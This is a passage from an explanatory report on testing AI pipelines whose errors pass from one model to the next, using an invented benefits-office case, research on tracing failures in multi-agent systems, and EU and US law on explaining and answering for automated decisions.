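*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed this approach for systems too complex to analyse whole, though it noted that researchers had no agreed formal definition of correctness for the learned parts. *ScenicProver* (2025) works with the probability that a system satisfies a contract. A pipeline's tester can combine such probabilities without assuming that failures are independent:

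chance that every contract holds ≥ 1 − sum of the chances that each one fails

With three contracts that each hold in 98% of cases, all three hold in at least 94%.

The statement "if A, then G" counts as true whenever A is false, so a handwritten letter that the scanner garbles breaks no contract, even if the resulting label is bad. The office therefore also has to measure how often its assumptions fail and decide who handles those letters. Tools for joining contracts are still immature. *CUBICS* (2026) describes how upstream guarantees could serve as evidence for downstream assumptions, but it tests only single components and leaves joining them to future work.

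A contract that covers only an output's format gives little protection. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* put 60 cases based on consumer complaints through a decision stage, an audit stage and an escalation stage, all run by the model GLM-5.2. When the researcher removed, compressed or contradicted some of the evidence, success fell at every stage, while the share of outputs in the correct format tended to rise. Among correctly formatted outputs, the audit stage always noticed the damaged evidence, but the escalation stage never recovered from it. These scores rely on the model's own judgements, so they are only a rough guide.

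### Replace an output with a checked one

This procedure measures how many decisions change because of an upstream model's errors. Staff take archived letters with their case records and label each letter without seeing the model's answer. They run the scoring rule once with the model's labels and once with their own, then count the people whose decision differs between the two runs.

As an illustration, take an invented archive of 1,000 letters. The 30 points for "distressed" can decide who reaches the 50 needed for a phone call only if the person has a health condition on file, worth 20, and no flag. There are 300 such people in the archive. Another 60 have a flag and get a call anyway, and the other 640 cannot reach 50 points. The office replaces only the tone labels and leaves the flags alone:

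| | Letters | Wrong tone labels | Decisions that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label can decide the outcome | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Label cannot decide it | 700 | 30 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 30 |

The model correctly identifies whether the writer is distressed in 94% of letters, so it passes a component test that requires 90%. But its error rate is 10% on letters where the label affects whether the office phones the writer, and about 4% on the rest. These errors changed 30 decisions. In 24 of them the office failed to phone a distressed person, and in the other 6 it made a needless call. The office phoned 120 people, including those 6. With checked labels it would have phoned 138, so it missed 17% of the people it should have phoned.

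In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used this method on an image-captioning system. Paid online workers corrected one component's output at a time, and the researchers then reran the rest of the system. The system improved by 18% when workers corrected the output of the component that detected objects and activities, by 3% for the one that wrote possible captions, and by 27% for the one that chose among them. The designers had assumed that their effort was better spent on the detector.

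One caption got worse after the workers removed a wrong word from the detector's list, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and wrote about a person instead. A downstream component can come to depend on upstream errors, so a fall in quality after a correction doesn't mean the correction was wrong. The procedure also doesn't test whether the downstream rule is right. If a threshold of 50 points is too high, some people who should get a call won't, even if every label is correct.

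Upstream errors matter much more in some systems than in others. *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions* (2026) sorted the results of a two-step task by whether each step was right. In the weakest models, a mistake in the first step almost always led to a wrong answer in the second. The best models did better mainly because they made fewer mistakes in the first step, and were not much better at recovering from them. By contrast, in *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), which checks AI-written reviews of scientific papers, entries with upstream faults accounted for only 15.7% of downstream errors on one path and 3.2% on the other, so improving the upstream model would leave most of the errors in place.

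A variant that takes less work is to compare the pipeline's final results with and without a component. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends this where feasible, but warns that it is a poor measure of a component's own quality when that component affects later steps.

### Run counterfactual pairs through to the decision

A tester can look for unequal treatment without knowing the correct decision by running both members of a counterfactual pair through the whole pipeline and checking whether they get the same result. Software engineers call such an expected relationship between two outputs a metamorphic relation. In one of Chowdhury and D'Souza's examples, adding artificial fog to a picture should not make a detector report new objects. Rickman's test with gender-swapped care records stopped at the summaries, whereas a whole-pipeline test continues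 to the decision.

Suppose the office prepares two versions of each letter in the invented archive. Both contain the same facts, but one is in fluent English and the other has the phrasing of someone writing in a second language. In the second-language version, 25 letters lose the label "distressed" and 25 others gain it. A component test that compared how often the model chose "distressed" for each version would find no gap.

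The fluent versions lead to 126 phone calls and the second-language versions to 114. Switching from fluent to second-language wording removes the label from some people and adds it to others. The model might, for instance, read blunt sentences about illness as neutral and blunt sentences about money as distressed. Of the 25 people who lose the label, 15 lose a call as a result, while only 3 of those who gain the label gain a call. If the wording made no difference to who got a call, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

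The office should also run some letters through the pipeline twice, unchanged, because randomness in a model's word choice can be enough to change a few decisions. Staff need to check that each rewritten letter keeps the original's facts and urgency and doesn't contradict the case record. The test's main weakness is that it can't detect a pipeline that treats everyone equally badly, such as one that ignores every plea for help.

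### Inject errors at the rates found in each group

An office can estimate how a model's errors would affect decisions before it puts the model to use. It needs archived cases with checked flags, and the model's miss and false-alarm rates for each group. Those rates can come from the same validation sample that analysts use to correct labels statistically. A program randomly removes flags at the miss rate and adds them at the false-alarm rate, then runs the scoring rule. It repeats this several hundred times and calculates the average number of wrong decisions in each group.

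In the earlier sample of 100 letters, the model missed 10% of first-language writers in need and 30% of second-language writers in need. Suppose the archive contains 100 people in need from each group, and that 40 of the first-language writers and 20 of the second-language writers would get a call even without a flag. On average, 6 first-language writers (10% of 60) and 24 second-language writers (30% of 80) then get no call because the model failed to flag them. The second group's rate of missed calls is four times the first's, although the model's miss rate is only three times as high.

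The effect also depends on where an error enters. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted false information into question-answering systems built from several copies of a Qwen model. They tested six arrangements and three model sizes. When every model that read the shared input received the false information, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, and accuracy in one arrangement fell from 38% to 8%. When only one model received it, average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

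The benefits office resembles the more vulnerable case, because one misreading of a letter can make the label, the flag and the summary all wrong. Random injection spreads errors evenly within a group and treats each output separately, so it would probably understate the harm. A more realistic test would copy whole sets of wrong outputs from letters the model has misread.

Yu and colleagues also used measurements of individual models to predict how much an error would disturb the pipeline's final answer. They measured how strongly each model responded to errors in its input, then combined these responses along the connections between the models. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for predictions made directly from the inserted error.

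### Replay archived cases before an update

Before the office accepts a new model version, it can run its archived cases through the old and new versions and list everyone whose decision changes. Staff then read those letters, along with a sample of the rest. In the invented archive, an update to the tone model gives these results:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tone labels | 940 | 955 |
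| Wrong labels where the label can decide | 30 | 36 |
| Wrong labels elsewhere | 30 | 9 |
| Phone calls | 120 | 110 |
| Distressed people who miss a call | 24 | 32 |

The update would pass a component test, since accuracy rises from 94% to 95.5%. But the new version corrects 10 of the old version's wrong decisions and makes 16 new ones. Wu and colleagues found similar self-defeating improvements, though here the downstream rule is fixed. Staff could discover the problem by reading only the 26 letters whose decisions changed.

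A replay is useful only if it reproduces what originally happened. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state several times. The restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved files didn't include the random number generator's position in its sequence. Once the researchers restored that position too, all 24 matched the original run.

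An office should therefore rerun the old version first and compare the results with its original decisions. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, an exact match may be impossible because the office cannot control the randomness. The office can instead run each case several times and compare how often each decision occurs. Archived letters also become dated, since last year's letters will not include kinds of claim that are new this year.

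### How many cases to test

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that occurs in 1% of cases, a tester needs 299 independent cases. The chance that *n* cases all escape the fault is 0.99 to the power of *n*, so the calculation is:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99 ≈ 298.1

For rare faults, dividing 3 by the fault rate gives nearly the same answer. If a fault occurs in one case out of 1,000, the test needs about 3,000 cases.

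The rule applies separately to each group. If second-language writers with a health condition send 5% of the letters, a random sample would need about 6,000 letters to include 299 of theirs, so sampling that group directly means testing far fewer letters. Several letters from one claimant are not independent, because the model may misread that person's style every time. The tester also has to recognise the fault when it appears, which is difficult if the fault is something missing from a summary.

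A tester needs far more cases to compare how often a fault occurs in two groups than to see it once. The standard formula gives roughly 2,300 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference when a fault affects 2% of one group and 1% of the other. Counterfactual pairs can reduce this number because each letter serves as its own comparison.

### Tracing a failure to its component

When a test finds a wrong decision, someone has to work out where the error began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a fault from the point where it first becomes visible and from its final symptom. For the man who had fallen, these could be the missed flag, the low score and the suspended payment. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReCast* that the original mistake can look plausible because its effects appear only several steps later.

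Most research on tracing concerns multi-agent systems that answer questions or use software, where one task may take dozens of steps. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected the 184 failures that Chen and colleagues later re-examined. It defined the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours finding these errors and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

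The researchers then asked language models to do the same from the logs. Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise on 220 new failures with fuller records, and also let the tracing program rerun the system from a suspected step. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps backwards. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on short logs averaging 9 steps and long ones averaging 29. The best results were:

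| Study | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| *FALAT*, short logs | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| *FALAT*, long logs | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues, short logs | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long logs | 82.1% | 39.3% |

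Tracing has improved quickly, but even the best models in the newest study named the wrong step about half the time on short logs and three fifths of the time on long ones. These figures seem to come from only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so small differences mean little. On another collection, the method in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found the right step in 28% to 31% of cases, compared with 2% to 4% for a language model that only read the log.

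A model's internal activity may sometimes contain information about which step caused a failure, even when the model's answer is wrong. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models. For one Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. This method requires access to the model's internals and a set of failures with known causes, which few customers have.

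High tracing scores can also be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), always blaming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of the failures in the paper's own collection were omissions, where an agent gave up early and the label went to the point where it stopped. Only 66 of 596 failures had a decisive step that a replay could confirm, and on those, blaming the last step did little better than chance. Many harms in a benefits office are also omissions, such as a phone call nobody made, and may have no single step to blame.

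A stronger test of a diagnosis is to act on it and see whether the result changes. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a suspected step, reruns everything after it, and attributes the failure to that step if at least one replacement leads to success. But a rerun can succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often this happens, using 62 failures in a simulated online shop's back office. They restarted each failed run at a random step with the agent's original action, and 27.7% of the reruns succeeded without any repair. If every attempt had that chance of succeeding, three attempts at a useless repair would produce at least one success 62% of the time.

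Canale and Soulis therefore subtract the success rate of a placebo, a rerun from the same step with the original action. Grok 4.7 did best of 13 recent models, though its lead was not statistically significant. Its single-step repairs raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model found a repair that worked. Another model, asked twice about the same failures, chose the same step only 74% of the time, so one diagnosis is weak evidence even from a model that does well on average. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures how changing a step shifts the range of outcomes, but its validation used only synthetic cases.

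A faulty component seems easier to find when the tester can compare it with a working version. When Yu and colleagues deliberately disabled one component, their method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the component whose behaviour had changed most. Their method's false positive rate was 5%, compared with 23%. A benefits pipeline is also much shorter than most of these systems, so staff can replace each output in turn and see which replacement corrects the decision.

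Testers have to agree on what counts as the cause of a failure. Suppose the model misses a risk flag in a letter, and an official who should have read the letter doesn't. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the model made the decisive error, because its error came first and correcting it would have prevented the harm. Chen and colleagues would blame the official, because they assign a failure to a later checker who was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. An office that reports how often its model is at fault needs to state which definition it uses.

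### Limits of the tests

If staff cannot agree on 8 of the 24 distressed people whom the old model missed, the office can report between 16 and 24 missed calls, using the kind of range that Nakamura and colleagues propose. It should keep those letters in the test, since they may most need a careful reader. Counterfactual pairs avoid the problem of disagreement, but only for questions about equal treatment.

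The office could estimate how many people it wrongly left without a call by phoning a random 100 of the 880 it had not selected. If 3 needed urgent help, the best estimate would be about 26 of the 880, with a plausible range from 5 to 75. The office could not get even this imprecise an estimate from archived records. A lender could learn in the same way by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse, though it would lose money on some of them and could leave them with debts they can't repay.

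An organisation without access to a supplier's model can still test it as a black box. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) tests every combination of the components that the tester can change, with repeated runs to separate real effects from chance. Its example compared 18 versions of a question-answering system on 50 questions. With no retrieved documents, the largest model scored 1.13 out of 2 and the smallest 0.36, but the gap narrowed when the system retrieved relevant documents. Testing the models alone would have exaggerated the benefit of the larger one. Such a test can show that a supplier's component matters but not why it fails, and its results go out of date if the supplier changes the model without notice.

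Officials are the hardest part to test, because they may read more carefully when they know somebody is watching. An office can randomly vary which officials see a summary during ordinary work, and use access logs to check how often they open the original letter. It should keep checking after the trial ends. If officials open 80% of letters during the test week and 30% a month later, the office should use the lower figure to calculate the end-to-end error rate.

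## Explaining, correcting and answering for a pipeline's decision

Suppose the man who had fallen asks the benefits office why it suspended his payment. The office can reply that he missed an appointment and sent no evidence of his hospital stay. If he asks why nobody phoned him, it can say that his priority score was 20 and that it phones people who score 50 or more. Both answers are accurate, but neither mentions the tone label or the missing risk flag, which is where his case went wrong. He might respond by sending proof of his health condition, but the office already has that on file, so his score would stay at 20.

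It would help him more to learn that software had classified his letter as "angry", that "distressed" was nearly as probable, and that he would have received a phone call if it had chosen "distressed". He could dispute that label in a sentence. But the office can tell him this only if it has kept the label and its probabilities, and some organisations don't show people the intermediate output. Asylum applicants in the UK, for instance, cannot see the summaries of their interviews.

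### Explanations passed between companies

Hopkins and colleagues studied how accurate an explanation can be when different companies own the parts of a pipeline. In their example, an employer has to explain the score that a hiring tool gave an applicant. The score depends on the applicant's details, *x*, and on the outputs of other companies' models:

score = *h*( *x*, *f*₁(*x*), …, *f*ₙ(*x*) )

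The employer owns only *h*. It needs a local linear explanation, which estimates how much a small change in each detail would affect this applicant's score. It can produce one for *h* by trying many slightly altered inputs, but it doesn't have the same access to the upstream models. It therefore multiplies the suppliers' explanations by its own, following the chain rule from calculus.

Errors in explaining each model also multiply when the explanations are combined. Suppose each spelling mistake in a loan description raises a text score by 0.02, and each 0.01 on the text score adds 2 points to a lender's risk score. One mistake then adds 4 points. If the supplier and the lender each overestimate their model's effect by 25%, the combined explanation gives 6.25 points, 56% too high.

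The formal result covers *d* models in a single line. It assumes that each company's estimation errors average zero and are independent of everything upstream. The expected squared error of the final explanation is then at most:

*C*^(*d*−1) × (error at the first model) + *K* × (1 + *C* + … + *C*^(*d*−2))

*C* and *K* are constants that depend on how strongly the models respond to their inputs and how noisy the companies' estimates are. If *C* is 2 and both *K* and the first error are 1, the limit rises from 1 to 3, 7 and 15 as the chain grows from one model to four. Hopkins and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but that holds only if *C* is greater than 1. If *C* were 0.5 and the other values stayed the same, the limit would never pass 2, however long the chain.

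They also ran a simulation with small neural networks and artificial data, varying the chain's length and its width (how many suppliers fed each model). In each of 50 runs, they compared the chained explanations for 100 inputs with those from somebody who could query the whole system. As chains became longer or wider, the two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions. A person who followed the chained explanation also had to change more about themselves to reverse the outcome.

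The simulation used no real applicants or language models, so it cannot show how misleading the explanations are in practice. The theorem assumes that outputs change smoothly, but a risk flag jumps from "no" to "yes". Most small changes to a letter would leave the flag unchanged, but one more word might switch it. A linear explanation is poorly suited to that kind of output, even when it comes from a single model.

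Hopkins and colleagues conclude that a law requiring explanations would have to limit how long or wide supply chains can be, or demand more accurate explanations from suppliers as the chains grow. An organisation could also query the whole chain itself. They assume that most would not, because a single explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries. That is too many to run for every applicant, but may be reasonable for the few who challenge a decision.

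### Recourse, repair, reparation and prevention

An explanation is useful mainly because it lets somebody put things right, which can mean several things. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, separate four responses to harm in AI supply chains. For the man who had fallen, they might look like this:

| Response | Meaning | What the office could do |
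|---|---|---|
| Recourse | Stop the harm | Resume his payments while someone rereads the letter |
| Repair | Return him to his earlier position | Pay what he missed and correct the label, the flag and his case record |
| Reparation | Compensate him | Refund the bank charges he ran up without an income |
| Prevention | Stop the harm before it happens | Take tone labels out of the scoring rule, or test them for that use |

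Elsewhere in machine learning, "recourse" usually means the steps a person can take to reverse a decision. The wider meaning is more useful here because the man could do little about a label he hadn't seen.

An office can easily provide one of these and neglect the others. If it resumes the payments but leaves the suspension on file, the model may cite that suspension in its next summary. Staff therefore have to correct the earliest wrong output, rerun every later step and tell anyone else who received a copy. This requires the same map of users and stored records as an end-to-end test.

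All of this depends on whether a remedy is achievable and whether the parties agree to it. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented example. A company updates its speech-to-text model, which improves overall but starts getting some medical terms wrong when doctors have certain accents. Another company's model uses the resulting notes to estimate patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and now underestimates it. Several hospitals decide not to renew their contracts with the sepsis company, which may not know that the speech company exists. Switching to a different sepsis model doesn't help a hospital if the new model uses the same faulty notes.

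A company that owned all the models could find and repair the fault more easily. But it would have less reason to admit the fault or pay for it, and the hospital might have to give up the whole package to get rid of one bad component. With separate companies, a patient could sue whichever was responsible, if somebody could trace the error. The example is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often such claims succeed, but it shows why each company can plausibly blame another, especially since a downstream company can't reverse an upstream change, as discussed earlier.

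### Which step is the decision

Legal rights often apply to a "decision", so a company that supplies only a score can argue that it has not made one. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. The agency told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to name the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

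Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

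The court held that producing the score was itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also pointed out that if a score counted only as preparation, the agency would not have to explain a decision it had not made, and the bank generally couldn't explain the score because it didn't have the information.

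This reasoning fits many pipelines, but whether it applies depends on facts that a court has to establish in each case. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the CJEU relied on the referring court's account of how lenders used the scores. If the same law applied in Colorado, it would probably not cover the child welfare score there, which changed two of 207 decisions, but it would probably cover a score that automatically triggers an investigation.

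The benefits office's tone label is harder to classify. In the invented archive of 1,000 letters, the label could determine whether 300 people got a phone call, but it made no difference to the other 700. The judgment is based on lenders' general practice, so it leaves open whether an output counts as a decision when it is decisive for only a minority of people. It is also unclear whether missing a phone call is a serious enough effect, though the man would have a good argument that it is, since a call might have saved his income. The judgment does not bind courts in the UK, which had left the EU before it was issued.

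Treating an upstream score as the decision can also recreate the same gap one step further upstream. If a credit agency bought a text score from another company, it might know as little about that score as the bank knows about the agency's. The text score would count as a decision only if the agency drew strongly on it.

### What the person can ask for

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which did not match the refusal.

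The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from this duty. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because most people could not use them. The judgment suggests that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

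That kind of explanation suits a pipeline well, because an organisation can find it by changing an input and rerunning the whole system, without combining explanations from several suppliers. The change must matter to the person, though. If the man learns that his score would have been 50 with a tone label of "distressed", he knows where to object. It is also true that his score would have been 50 with 30 more points, but that doesn't help him work out what to challenge.

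An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed a way to check that the company's explanation was genuine. Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose its formula, the value it gave the woman for each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not require such a list for everyone. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot bar access to all trade secrets in advance.

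The judgment also treats a company-generated credit profile as personal data, which the person can ask to see. By the same reasoning, a claimant could probably ask to see a tone label, a risk flag or a summary, even if a human made the final decision. Getting such an output corrected may be harder. An office could say that "angry" was the model's best guess and that the office recorded it accurately. The man's stronger argument would be that the office treated a guess as a fact.

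### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law places the duty to explain on the lender. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It must give the principal reasons, and these must relate to factors it actually scored. These rules, which are decades older than language models, contain no exception for a lender that doesn't understand the model it bought.

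However, the official commentary on Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short. This works when the factor's meaning is obvious, but much less well when the factor is a language model's score for a loan description.

Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a refusal is based on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The applicant can get a copy of the report and dispute errors with the agency, but has to go to the lender for the reasons. SCHUFA's defence, that its customers make the decisions, is close to what US lenders must tell applicants.

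### Preparatory tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone has complained. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing claims for public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness and marking students' work. The provider, which develops the system, has most of these duties, and the deployer, which uses it, has some.

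Article 6(3) makes an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, shows that this year's amendment kept the exception. The exception covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has already completed, checks for departures from earlier decision patterns, and preparatory tasks for an assessment. Almost every upstream model could count as "preparatory" if the term is read broadly.

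The main limit on the exception is that a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as health, behaviour or economic situation. Sorting post into themes such as "change of address" could well qualify for the exception. Labelling a letter's tone or flagging it as urgent looks much more like profiling, because it evaluates the writer's state.

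Summaries are harder to classify. A model that condenses an interview may not evaluate anyone, and its provider could reasonably call the task preparatory. Yet a summary can influence a decision through what it leaves out. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the EU's draft guidance does not allow a task to count as preparatory if its output contains a specific recommendation or evaluation. A summary that omitted an account of torture but recommended nothing would pass this test.

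That guidance, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), was published in May. Arthur Cox, another law firm, explains that it would treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. A provider could not avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. Freshfields says only components that are genuinely separable and purely procedural or preparatory would be excluded. Hogan Lovells points out that human oversight alone would not exempt a system either.

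Treating the parts as one system fits the evidence on composition much better than classifying each model alone. But the draft refers to several AI systems, and the Commission notes that not all decision software is AI. A rule that adds fixed points probably isn't AI, so a pipeline that ends in such simple arithmetic might not be scrutinized as a whole, which would be odd.

A provider that relies on the exception must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The amendment simplifies the registration but keeps it (Council of the European Union, 2026). The database gives regulators and journalists a list of systems to question. It is less useful to the person affected, because the act's own right to an explanation covers only decisions based on high-risk systems. A model that its provider has classified as preparatory would fall outside that right, even if it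 caused the error.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission's draft guidance gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for older systems intended for public authorities, so a welfare tool already in use could run for years before it has to comply. The guidance is not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

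### Where the duties should fall

Under Article 25 of the act, an organisation takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third condition closely fits the benefits office, which bought tone labels to help staff choose a style of reply, then used them to decide who needed urgent help. If that use counts as high-risk, the office would have to meet the provider's obligations for a model it did not build.

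The supplier would not always avoid responsibility, though. Under the draft guidance, a system that its provider markets for almost any purpose counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise.

As adopted in 2024, Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, warns that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles set out in the act. A contract between two companies does little to secure information or access from a supplier several steps away that neither knows about.

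There is a good case for placing most duties on the vendor, which knows how it trained the model, where the model tends to fail and when the next update is due. It can test the model once for all its customers, and a repair reaches all of them. A council that buys a text classifier may have no staff who can examine it. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues add that large model providers can impose contracts that disclaim responsibility, leaving smaller customers to bear the losses from faults they cannot repair.

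The vendor also has a strong reply. It doesn't know how an office uses a label, which other facts the office adds, or how carefully officials read the letters. If vendors were liable for every use, they might refuse to sell to welfare offices or withhold useful outputs such as probabilities. The deployer chose the threshold, can change it, and is the only party that can resume a payment.

Each party has information the other lacks, so it seems better to divide the duties by what each can do than to assign them all to one party. The vendor should disclose error rates, record versions and give notice of changes. The deployer should test the whole pipeline and answer to the person affected, including for errors that began with a supplier. The man should not have to find out who made the tone model before he can ask for a correction.

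This places a heavy burden on small organisations, which may be unable to get the information they need from a large supplier. Several councils buying together could insist on better terms, and a regulator could require every vendor to disclose the information. If an office still cannot find out how a label was produced, it can stop using the label in decisions about people's income. Staff could read those letters themselves, though this would be somewhat slower.
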